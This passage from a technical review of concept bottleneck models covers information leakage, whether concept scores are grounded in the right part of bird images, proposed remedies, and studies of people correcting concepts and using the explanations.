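The concept scores themselves also contain far more species information than the workers' answers. To trace it, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the picture each concept detector could use. They replaced an ordinary network, ResNet50, with BagNets, in which every feature depends on a small square of pixels. All four models below had separate features for each concept and learned from class-level concept labels only. A linear probe then predicted the species from the frozen scores:

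| Network | Visible area per feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Most of the species information in the ResNet50 scores evidently depends on more than a small patch. Some of that information may be legitimate. A patch of 9 × 9 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide can't contain a wing pattern or the outline of a beak, so the smaller BagNets also lose evidence that a person would use. The researchers caution that changing the network may change more than the visible area, and that they did not test every combination of design choices. They therefore present the sweep as evidence about mechanisms, not as an exact measure of how much each cause contributes to the accuracy.

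They also point out that BagNet-33's 43% is close to the 37% reference. The match is loose, because the same design reached only 25% when trained on per-image labels.

Training BagNet-33 to predict species and concepts together had a clearer effect. The accuracy of species predictions from its concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while its concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. The label loss pushed the scores away from the concepts and towards whatever distinguishes the species.

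Another source of species information is the length of the feature vector. A standard concept score is the product of two vector lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. A longer feature vector therefore makes all the scores more extreme, whatever the bird looks like. In a standard CBM, the lengths explained 99.7% of the variation in the scores. Fixing both lengths at 1 lowered species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4% but concept accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.6%. Part of the drop in species accuracy may instead occur because scores confined to the range from −1 to 1 give a label predictor little variation to use.

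### Heads in place of wings and tails

BagNets make it possible to trace each score to the patch that produced it. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the body part named by the concept:

| Body part | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

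With class-level labels, the model predicted many body, wing and tail concepts from the head. The head is the best guide to the species, and every photograph of a species has the same labels, so a patch from the head can predict "spotted wing" as accurately as a patch from the wing. Small patches limit how much of the image the detector uses, but don't ensure that it uses the right part of the bird. With per-image labels, the model relied less on heads, though tails and legs remained hard to locate. The test covers only concepts that the model correctly marked as present, so it doesn't show what causes false detections.

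In a second test, they blurred the body part that a concept refers to and measured how far the score fell. They repeated this with random patches and unrelated parts as controls. Both models had learned from class-level labels:

| Model | Range of scores | Fall after blurring the right part | Excess over a random patch | Excess over an unrelated part | Species prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
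| BagNet-33 | −1 to 1 | 0.437 | 0.355 | 0.153 | 29.1% |
| CEM | 0 to 1 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 19.4% |

Blurring the part that a concept describes changed the CEM's species prediction in almost a fifth of cases but barely changed the concept's score, so the concept scores would explain almost nothing about the new prediction. BagNet-33's scores changed much more, but mainly when the head was blurred. They fell by 0.755 on average for the head and by 0.135 for other parts.

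The two models differ in network, image cropping and score range, so the researchers compare figures only within each row. The sigmoid may partly cause the CEM's flat response. If a logit falls from 7 to 5, for example, the probability falls only from 0.999 to 0.993. Comparing logits would show whether the evidence had stayed the same.

The audit covers one dataset, and it doesn't test what happens when people correct the scores.

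### Earlier tests of location

In 2021, researchers found that concept detectors' heat maps for wing patterns and leg colours covered the whole bird. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) introduced a score for this problem, the share of cases in which the image region behind a concept matches the annotated body part. According to Saralajew and colleagues, most concepts failed that test in all eight networks it covered.

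In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out parts of images, including bird photographs from the CUB dataset. On CUB, covering the relevant body part changed a concept bottleneck model's concept scores by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. For a concept embedding model, the changes were 0.035 and 0.034. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail's colour after the tail was blacked out.

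They also tested artificial images of squares and triangles, in which the shape at one position doesn't predict the shape at another. Covering the relevant shape changed the CBM's score by 0.500, while covering another changed it by only 0.052. So an ordinary CBM can depend mostly on the right region if nothing else in the picture predicts the concept. In bird photographs, almost everything else predicts it, because a bird's head, wings and tail all indicate its species. Raman and colleagues prove that if concepts are strongly correlated, an accurate detector for one of them can exist that uses only the others.

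The CEM did worse on the artificial images, with changes of 0.380 and 0.355, so correlations in the data are not the only cause.

Concepts written by language models have similar problems. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) describes a model designed to base each concept on its own region of the image. Saralajew and colleagues report that, in the paper's tests of label-free CBMs, concept scores kept 87% to 90% of their value after the relevant region was deleted.

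### Birds with one attribute replaced

Blurred and blacked-out birds look unnatural, which may cause a network to make errors for reasons unrelated to the concept. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) instead generated pictures of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A model that has memorised each species' attributes will still predict a blue crown for this jay.

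When asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay. To get around this, Bader and colleagues generated two pictures together from the same random noise, one of the altered blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, the method averaged the two pictures' updates where they were similar and kept them separate elsewhere, and it gradually loosened this link. A question-answering model then checked the changed attribute, and people checked samples. The final set has 38,400 images, 50 for each of 768 combinations of species and attribute.

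The table shows how often each model marked the new, visible attribute as present, and how often it marked the one that had been replaced:

| Model | Concept labels | New attribute marked present | Old attribute marked present | Concept accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | Class-level | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| CBM, joint | Class-level | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
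| Separate network per concept | Class-level | 0.4% | 0.0% | 79.4% |
| CEM | Class-level | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| CBM, independent | Per-image | 32.8% | 26.4% | 85.3% |
| CBM, joint | Per-image | 27.1% | 32.9% | 86.0% |
| People | | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |

Both CBMs with class-level labels predicted the missing attribute more often than the visible one, despite a concept accuracy of about 97% on real photographs. This is strong evidence that they infer attributes from the species. Bader and colleagues also emphasise that every model detected the new attribute less than half of the time, which they describe as below chance. That comparison is less convincing because most attributes are absent from most birds, so a model should be expected to predict "absent" more than half of the time.

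The separate networks predicted "absent" almost every time and still scored 79.4% on real photographs. Any concept accuracy near 80% on CUB, including BagNet-9's 76.2%, should therefore be compared with that baseline.

The CEM marked the new attribute as present far more often than the old one, so its scores responded to the picture. This fits poorly with the audit, where a CEM's scores hardly changed with blurring. The two CEMs probably differ considerably, since the one in the audit had a concept accuracy of 94.9% on class-level labels. The style of the generated images may also account for some of the errors, because the main comparison is with real photographs, not with generated pictures of unaltered birds.

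Models like CLIP, which many label-free bottlenecks depend on, also did poorly. The task was to choose one option from each group of attributes. The best of six models picked the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people and 9.3% for guessing.

### Hard scores and independent training

Hard scores remove the information in the size of a score. In the example with four species, the whimbrel and the thrasher would both get a 1, and no label predictor could separate them. But the pattern of many hard scores can still reveal the species. In the audit, turning the class-level CBM's soft scores into hard ones lowered the probe's accuracy only from 69.0% to 68.5%. Under class-level labels, each species has its own list of zeros and ones, so a network that recognises the species can reproduce its list.

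Hard scores can greatly reduce accuracy if the vocabulary is incomplete. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega tested this in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). On Shapes3D, the model had to name an object's shape from concepts such as its size and colour, which carry no information about shape. An ordinary CBM was 100% accurate, which is possible only through leakage. A version whose label predictor used hard scores reached 29.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four shapes. On birds, where the concepts are informative, the same change lowered accuracy only from 77.6% to 75.5%.

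Independent training instead changes how the label predictor is trained. The predictor learns from the true concept labels, which are zeros and ones, so it doesn't learn that a score of 0.95 means whimbrel and 0.75 means thrasher, though any such differences remain in the scores. The error rate of Koh and colleagues' independent bird model was about four percentage points higher than that of their joint one, and the loss of accuracy grows when concepts are missing.

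Neither measure improves grounding much. The independent CBM recognised somewhat more of the replaced attributes in SUB than the joint one did, but it still predicted the missing attribute more often than the visible one.

### Labels for each photograph

Per-image labels address the cause of the circular inference, because a model can no longer get every concept right by recognising the species. In the audit, they reduced the preference for heads. In SUB, they lowered the rate at which the independent CBM predicted the missing attribute from 48.4% to 26.4%, but the model also detected fewer of the new attributes.

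People have to label every image, and the existing labels for CUB are unreliable. Bader and colleagues compared workers' labels with class-level labels for 17 attributes. They found that workers had marked an attribute in only 57.5% of the photographs of species that are supposed to have it. The 82% in the audit is higher because it also counts the many cases in which both labels mark an attribute as absent. Having several careful annotators label each image would help, but it would multiply the cost of labeling, which was already the main reason for looking for alternatives.

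Switching to per-image labels also lowers species accuracy, from 72.6% to 58.2% for the audited CBM, and doesn't prevent leakage. In the CEM, the accuracy that the visible scores could not account for rose from 7 to 15 points.

### Minimal concept bottleneck models

Almudévar and colleagues argue that ordinary training never creates a real bottleneck. The concept loss requires the score for "curved beak" to reveal whether the beak is curved, but nothing requires it to reveal only that. Their minimal CBM adds a penalty for everything else. Formally, the penalty reduces the information that a score z contains about the image x once the true concept value c is known, written I(Z; X | C). For yes-or-no concepts it comes down to a squared distance,

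γ (z − t)²,

where t is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and γ sets the strength. Suppose the logit for "curved beak" is 4.1 for whimbrels and 1.8 for thrashers. The ordinary concept loss is small for both, at 0.02 and 0.15. With γ at 1, the new penalty is 1.21 and 1.44, which pushes both logits towards 3 and removes the difference between the species. Training also adds random noise to the scores, so that any small differences that remain are hard to use.

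To measure leakage, the researchers left some known properties out of the vocabulary. They then calculated how much the concept layer reduced the uncertainty about these properties, beyond what the true concepts already revealed:

| Images | Leakage, ordinary CBM | Leakage, strongest penalty | Label accuracy, ordinary CBM | Label accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
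| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty works very well on simple scenes but much less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, even the strongest penalty removed hardly any of the measured leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage remains difficult for varied images. Concept accuracy barely changed, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on birds.

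They argue that the lower label accuracy is not a defect, because it shows that the model depends less on information outside the concepts. This is a fair reading for Shapes3D, where the ordinary CBM predicted shapes from concepts that don't describe shape. But low measured leakage can be misleading. With the weakest penalty, leakage on Shapes3D fell to 2.5% while label accuracy stayed at 100%, so plenty of information about shape was still reaching the label predictor.

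The comparison also understates how much hard scores reduce leakage. Almudévar and colleagues found no consistent reduction in models with hard scores, but they measured leakage in the concept layer before rounding, whereas the label predictor receives the rounded scores.

The penalty does not address grounding. With class-level labels, the target t for each concept is the same in every photograph of a species, so a network could satisfy the penalty perfectly by recognising the species and looking up its attributes.

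### Caption bottlenecks

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, July 2026) replaces the list of concept scores with text. A multimodal model writes five captions for an image, and a program replaces class names and related group names with neutral words such as "the object". A separate language network, trained only on these captions, predicts the class from each one, and the system averages the predictions. To find out which phrases matter, the researchers delete them one at a time and measure how far the score for the class falls.

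This design needs no predefined vocabulary, and the classifier never receives pixels or image vectors. On that basis, Cagliyan and colleagues call the architecture "leakage-free by construction". The captioning model is frozen, so training for the task can't add hidden information to its wording, but the wording can already carry some. If the captioning model tends to write "slender" for one species and "thin" for another, the classifier can learn that difference, although both words mean the same to a reader.

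We also don't know whether the captions describe what is visible. A captioning model that recognises a mallard may mention orange legs that are under water, and the caption will still mention them after the word "mallard" is removed. GPT-3.5 judged that 92% of the extracted phrases fitted their class, but a phrase can fit the class and still be wrong for the photograph. The researchers did not blur parts of the image to see whether the captions changed. Running the captioning model on SUB's images of altered birds would be another good test.

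On CUB, the system was 76.9% accurate, compared with 86.7% for CBM-Suite. On flowers it reached 84.2%, compared with 96.6% for LaBo, but on food photographs it did better than LaBo, with 93.7% against 82.2%. These systems use different image models, so the gaps don't isolate the effect of using text. Another drawback is that explanations no longer come from a small table of weights, because a large language network processes the captions. The method also can't explain an image classifier that already exists.

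### When leakage may be useful

Most of these remedies assume that leakage is a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that a model with an incomplete vocabulary needs some leakage. Without a concept for the wing band, for example, the model can tell scarlet macaws from green-winged macaws only through leakage. Complete vocabularies are rare, and few users would accept the loss of accuracy from removing leakage when the vocabulary is incomplete.

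He proposes controlling leakage instead of eliminating it. He calls leakage benign if the additional information makes up for what the concepts leave out, and if the information about each concept stays in the component that a person would change to correct that concept.

To encourage this, he adds a loss term that measures the error in the predicted label when all concept scores are replaced with their true values. Storing a second copy of "hooked beak" among the model's unnamed values then doesn't help, because the label predictor already has the true value. Since neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, the model should instead use that space for what the concepts don't cover, such as the wing band, though this is an unproven hypothesis. Setting randomly chosen concepts to their true values during training has a similar effect in CEMs.

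He tested the idea on CUB with only 22 concepts. The leaky model also had 500 unnamed values, and he compared it with an independently trained CBM:

| | Independent CBM | Leaky model with the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |

For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also listed the five inputs with the largest weights. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, almost as many as the 4.5 shared by two independent CBMs that differed only in their random starting values. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0. He concludes that the leaky model is no less interpretable by the usual measures, but concedes that some leaky models barely respond to corrections unless they are trained this way.

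The result counters the claim that leakage always ruins a concept model, but it is weaker evidence that the explanations are good. The overlap shows which inputs have the largest individual weights, but 500 smaller contributions can together outweigh them. The leaky model's accuracy was also 26 percentage points higher, and the 22 concepts alone are unlikely to explain that difference. A high concept AUC wouldn't show that the explanations are good either, because a network that infers attributes from the species also gets a high AUC on class-level labels.

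Critics of leakage object that it prevents readers from reconstructing how the model reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete set of concepts can never give a full explanation, and that a partial explanation of an accurate model is more useful than an equally partial one of an inaccurate model. This is persuasive only if readers know roughly how much the explanation leaves out. Debot and Marra's test could provide that estimate by removing the side channel and counting how many predictions change.

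Critics also warn that hidden information can make models rely on misleading correlations, which fail when conditions change. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern but considers it a problem with neural networks in general. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some of this leakage can be harmless, but want researchers to identify its source before attributing a model's accuracy to its concepts.

For explanations, keeping the extra information in a separate channel is clearly better than mixing it into the scores for named concepts. A reader who sees "22 named concepts, plus other visual evidence" knows that something is missing, but if the same information is inside the score for "curved beak", the reader will mistake it for a fact about the beak. Both arrangements meet Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, as long as corrections work.

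## What people can do with concept explanations

People can both read and change a concept explanation. A birdwatcher can check whether the concept scores fit the photograph, replace any that don't, and see how the predicted species changes. Knab and colleagues point out that people can also change a correct score to see, for example, what the model would predict if a room were less bright. Most experiments on corrections test only the model, because a program makes the corrections instead of a person.

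### Choosing which score to correct

Suppose the toy classifier from the beginning receives a photograph of a northern cardinal standing in tall grass. The last two columns show how the macaw's lead over the cardinal would change if a person set each score to 0 or 1:

| Concept | Score | Weight for macaw | Weight for cardinal | Weight for mallard | Change in lead if set to 0 | Change in lead if set to 1 |
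|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked beak | 0.7 | +3 | −2 | −1 | −3.5 | +1.5 |
| Red plumage | 0.9 | +2 | +3 | −2 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| Webbed feet | 0.5 | −2 | −2 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2.9 | 0.3 | −0.5 | | |

The model predicts a macaw, with a lead of 2.6 over the cardinal. A birdwatcher might start by setting the least certain score, "webbed feet", to 0. The totals become 3.9, 1.3 and −2.5, but the lead stays the same because webbed feet count equally against both birds. She then sets "hooked beak" to 0, which changes the totals to 1.8, 2.7 and −1.8, and the model predicts a cardinal. If she had started with the beak, the concept that could change the lead most, she would have needed only one correction.

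An intervention policy is a rule for choosing which concept to correct next. Almudévar and colleagues compared correcting the least confident scores first with choosing at random. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a policy trained by reinforcement learning and a method that stores earlier corrections to help with later ones. The order of corrections matters a great deal when the vocabulary is long. One policy described in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) halved the error after 12 corrections on average, compared with 43 for random selection.

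### Corrections taken from annotations

Koh and colleagues tested corrections with an oracle, a program that looks up the annotated value of a concept. For the knee X-rays, it corrected the concepts in a fixed order chosen on separate validation images. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. This task suits corrections because radiologists assign the grade from the same clinical signs. When Almudévar and colleagues corrected concepts that carry little information about the label, as in Shapes3D, accuracy hardly changed.

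The effect of corrections also depended on the training method. Without corrections, the independently trained model was slightly worse than the others, but it was the best once the oracle had corrected all ten concepts. Its label predictor had learned from the annotators' values, which are what the oracle supplies. A jointly trained model that gave concept errors very little weight (λ = 0.01) became slightly less accurate when corrected. Corrections also helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer label predictor with a linear one, and they could not explain why. This is a drawback because linear predictors are the easiest to interpret.

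For the bird images, Koh and colleagues asked the oracle about one attribute at a time, such as wing colour, and each answer set all the concepts for that attribute. The oracle answered only if the relevant part of the bird was visible. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several questions, because the order was random.

They call the bird results optimistic because the oracle never makes a mistake and gives every bird of a species the same attributes. For a female cardinal, it could answer "red", which helps the model identify the species even though the bird in the photograph is brown. A birdwatcher who correctly answered "brown" might make the prediction worse.

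### True corrections that make predictions worse

Corrections that raise average accuracy can still make some correct predictions wrong. When Shi and colleagues raised the scores of detected concepts on CUB, they fixed 61% of the wrong predictions but spoiled 10% of the correct ones. Because most predictions were already correct, the totals were closer than these rates suggest: they fixed the predictions for about 14% of the test images and spoiled them for about 8%. On ImageNet, they fixed 41% of the wrong predictions and spoiled 2.7% of the correct ones.

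One cause is that the label predictor has learned to use the score for something other than the concept it is named after. In the earlier example of leakage, the "curved beak" score was usually 0.95 for whimbrels and 0.75 for curve-billed thrashers, and the label predictor used the difference to tell them apart. Suppose a birdwatcher sees that a thrasher's beak is curved and raises the score from 0.75 to 1. The birdwatcher means only that the beak is curved, but the label predictor uses the higher score as evidence for a whimbrel. The whimbrel's total rises from 0.52 to 1.00 and the thrasher's from 0.56 to 0.94, so the model switches from the right species to the wrong one.

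Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found this effect in pictures of two kinds of fictional robot. They generated the robots from a list of body parts and a known rule, so they knew every true concept value. An ordinary network identified 88% of the robots correctly. These are the results for a standard concept bottleneck, with corrections that were always true:

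| Concepts | No corrections | Up to one per robot | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7 concepts in the rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| 12 concepts that annotators would list from the training images | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| The same 12, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| 12 concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.1% |
| 12 single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.4% |

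With the right concepts, one correction per robot was enough to make the model more accurate than the ordinary network. True corrections made the model less accurate with all three automated vocabularies, and in one case left it barely better than chance.

To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's own scores to 0 or 1 without correcting any mistakes. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the label predictor had been using the exact size of the scores, which any correction erases. They saw the same drop in accuracy on two real datasets.

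The second row of the table has a different problem, because the training images showed only six of the ten foot shapes. The vocabulary had no concept for the other four, so people had nothing to correct for those shapes. With every listed concept corrected, the model identified 92% of the robots with foot shapes seen in training but only 77% of the rest.

The vectors in a concept embedding model can make up for missing concepts, but they also make corrections less reliable. Correcting a concept only selects its "present" or "absent" vector, and both depend on the image. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added speckled noise to test images and then corrected every concept. An ordinary CBM became as accurate as on clean images, but the embedding model did not, because its vectors still carried the effects of the noise. A radiologist using the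 embedding model could correct every concept for a grainy X-ray and still get a wrong answer.

MixCEM splits each concept's vector into a fixed part and a part r that depends on the image. It multiplies r by 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the concept's probability p in bits. If p is 0.9, H is 0.47 and r keeps 53% of its strength. If p is 0.5, H is 1 and r drops to zero. Noisy images tend to produce uncertain concept predictions, so the model relies less on r when it is likely to be misleading. On noisy animal photographs with only a tenth of the concepts available, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than the ordinary embedding model's.

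### Mistaken corrections

People also make mistakes when they correct a model's concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that models in which less information bypasses the concepts gain more from right corrections but also lose more from wrong ones.

Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time. With the seven concepts in the rule, one correction per robot raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%, but correcting every concept raised it only to 86.0%, because each extra answer could replace a correct score with a wrong one. So a person who isn't certain should correct only the few concepts that matter most.

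They also had a language model look at the images and make the corrections. It too was right about 80% of the time, but the CBM got only 11% of the possible gain from its corrections, compared with 42% from the simulated expert's. The language model did no better than chance on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers about knees, the two gains also swapped. The average accuracy of a person or program is therefore a poor guide to how useful their corrections will be.

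A reasonable-looking change to the model can also remove most of the benefit of correcting concepts. A developer might give knees no weight because the knee detector performed at chance. Doing so made the model more accurate before corrections, but correcting every concept then added only one or two points instead of about eight.

In another test, the model labelled only the images it could classify with high confidence and left the rest to a person. Skirzyński and colleagues used images of completed Sudoku boards, with 27 concepts that record whether each row, column and block is valid. At a target accuracy of 99% on hard-to-read boards, an ordinary network labelled 4% of the boards and the CBM labelled 59%. When a person verified up to three concepts on each remaining board, the work saved rose to 67%, after subtracting the effort of checking. Verifying all 27 concepts saved no more work.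 This task suits CBMs unusually well, because a board is valid exactly when all its concepts are true.

### Predicting the model's answer

Studies with real participants measure whether people like an explanation, whether they can use it to predict the model's output, and whether it helps them notice when the model is wrong.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, studied prediction with 125 online workers. Each saw ten photographs of scenes, marked which of the listed concepts were present, and chose which of four classes the model had predicted. The interface did the arithmetic and updated the class scores as they marked concepts. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts:

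| Explanation | Share of present concepts found | Correct class | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

For the concept groups, an answer counted as the "correct class" if the concepts a participant marked gave the highest score to the class the model had predicted. The researchers chose photographs for which the true concepts always gave the model's answer, so someone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. These participants scored about 35 points lower because they made mistakes in recognising concepts. They did hardly better than the group with example images, and took longer.

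The workers also chose how many concepts they would like an explanation to have, knowing that shorter explanations matched the model less often. Given five options, 82% of them chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. But the study found no benefit in prediction from using more than eight, so people may prefer more concepts than they can use.

### Catching the model's errors

Bucher and colleagues used their 2018 text bottleneck to test whether people could detect a classifier's errors. Participants saw 1,000 images with the model's captions, questions and answers. For each of 80 kinds of object, they judged whether the text left it out, mentioned it when it was absent, or described it correctly. They found 308 of the 614 objects that the classifier had missed and 213 of the 588 that it had wrongly reported, or 43% of all errors. About 60% of the errors they flagged were real. The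 paper doesn't state how many people took part.

A classifier trained for the same task found 36% of the errors, and 42% of its warnings were correct. People did better than the classifier, which also received the image and the text. But no group saw the images and predicted labels without the text, so we can't tell how much the text helped people.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each, as either melanoma or a harmless growth. They could see the model's predictions and adjust its 22 concepts with sliders. The seven who adjusted concepts were only slightly more accurate than the five who did not (78.6% compared with 78.0%). The changes often made the concept scores more accurate without improving the model's diagnosis, which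 suggests that the model and the experts weighed the concepts differently.

The model was right about only 70% of the images, but the experts agreed with it 82% of the time when they left its concepts alone. When they changed a concept, they had agreed with its original answer only 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that changing concepts helps people calibrate their trust. However, people are more likely to adjust a model's concepts when they already doubt its answer, so doubt may have prompted the changes.

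In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 14 hands of Blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing the concepts, such as the total of the player's cards, raised players' accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Letting players change the concepts with sliders did not significantly improve accuracy, but it increased agreement with the model from 77% to 87%, which Furby and colleagues see as a risk of over-trust. However, they counted a move as agreement if it matched any answer the model gave while the player adjusted the concepts, so a player could move the sliders until the model recommended the move they already planned to make.

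The largest of these studies is also the most recent. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 363 people to tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones and 342 people to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items. The models used six concepts and gave the wrong label for two of the ten items. Participants were accurate at these rates:

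| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% | 89% |

For the sparrows, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than people without support, but neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the label. The best group scored three percentage points higher than the 80% the model would have scored alone.

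About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Among the rest, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone. This comparison could overstate the benefit of concepts, because people who change them may also be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the same kind of participant made no difference for the emails. This only partly answers the concern, since care may matter more when comparing unfamiliar birds.

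When the model got an email wrong, people who saw concepts they couldn't change were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label, so the concepts reduced undue reliance on the model. For sparrows the model got wrong, the published averages imply that people were right about 70% of the time without support, 55% with the label alone, 50% with concepts they couldn't change and 60% with concepts they could. The differences for sparrows weren't significant, but they give no sign that showing concepts alone protects people from a wrong answer. A plausible explanation may even make the wrong answer more convincing.

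How much people like an explanation is a poor guide to how well they can use it. In the Blackjack study, players with the accurate model rated its explanations 0.78 out of 1 when they saw concepts and 0.74 when they saw no explanation. In the sparrow study, people who changed concepts were more accurate than those who saw only the label, but they rated the model lower on whether it could outperform a novice.

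### Fewer concepts, and concepts people can see

These studies provide better evidence about what people like and how well they predict a model's answer than about whether they catch its errors. Even so, they support using far fewer concepts than most models do. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32 concepts per explanation, and their results favour about eight. At the pace of their participants who checked 32 concepts, checking all 112 bird concepts would take almost three minutes per photograph.

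A model could keep a long vocabulary and display only part of it. Displays usually show the concepts that contribute most to the prediction, but their scores aren't always the ones that most need checking. In the robot experiment, correcting the knee scores mattered most because the knee detector was so poor. A better display would also include uncertain concepts that could change the label. Grouping related concepts helps too, because one question about wing colour is easier to answer than separate questions about red, black and brown wings.

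A concept's name should describe something that people can see and agree on. Bogani and colleagues found more benefit from changing concepts such as "striped chest" than from changing ones such as "operational tone" in an email, although the tasks also differed in familiarity. They also chose sparrow photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible, and checked every label by hand. Few real vocabularies meet that standard. In the LaBo study, for example, people rarely recognised a phrase in the pictures that CLIP matched best with it, and in the BotCL study people often disagreed even about regions marked by hand.

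A concept should also be easier for the model to recognise than the class it explains. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers for the concepts and compared how well these recognised the concepts with how well the model being explained recognised the classes. They used normalised average precision, which adjusts for how rare each concept or class is. Kitchens scored 33.9%, while the five main concepts in the kitchen explanation ranged from 24.8% for "work surface" to 2.8% for "doorframe". For CUB, the median was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. If a model recognises kitchens more reliably than doorframes, a person who corrects "doorframe" may be changing a score that had little to do with how the model recognised the kitchen.
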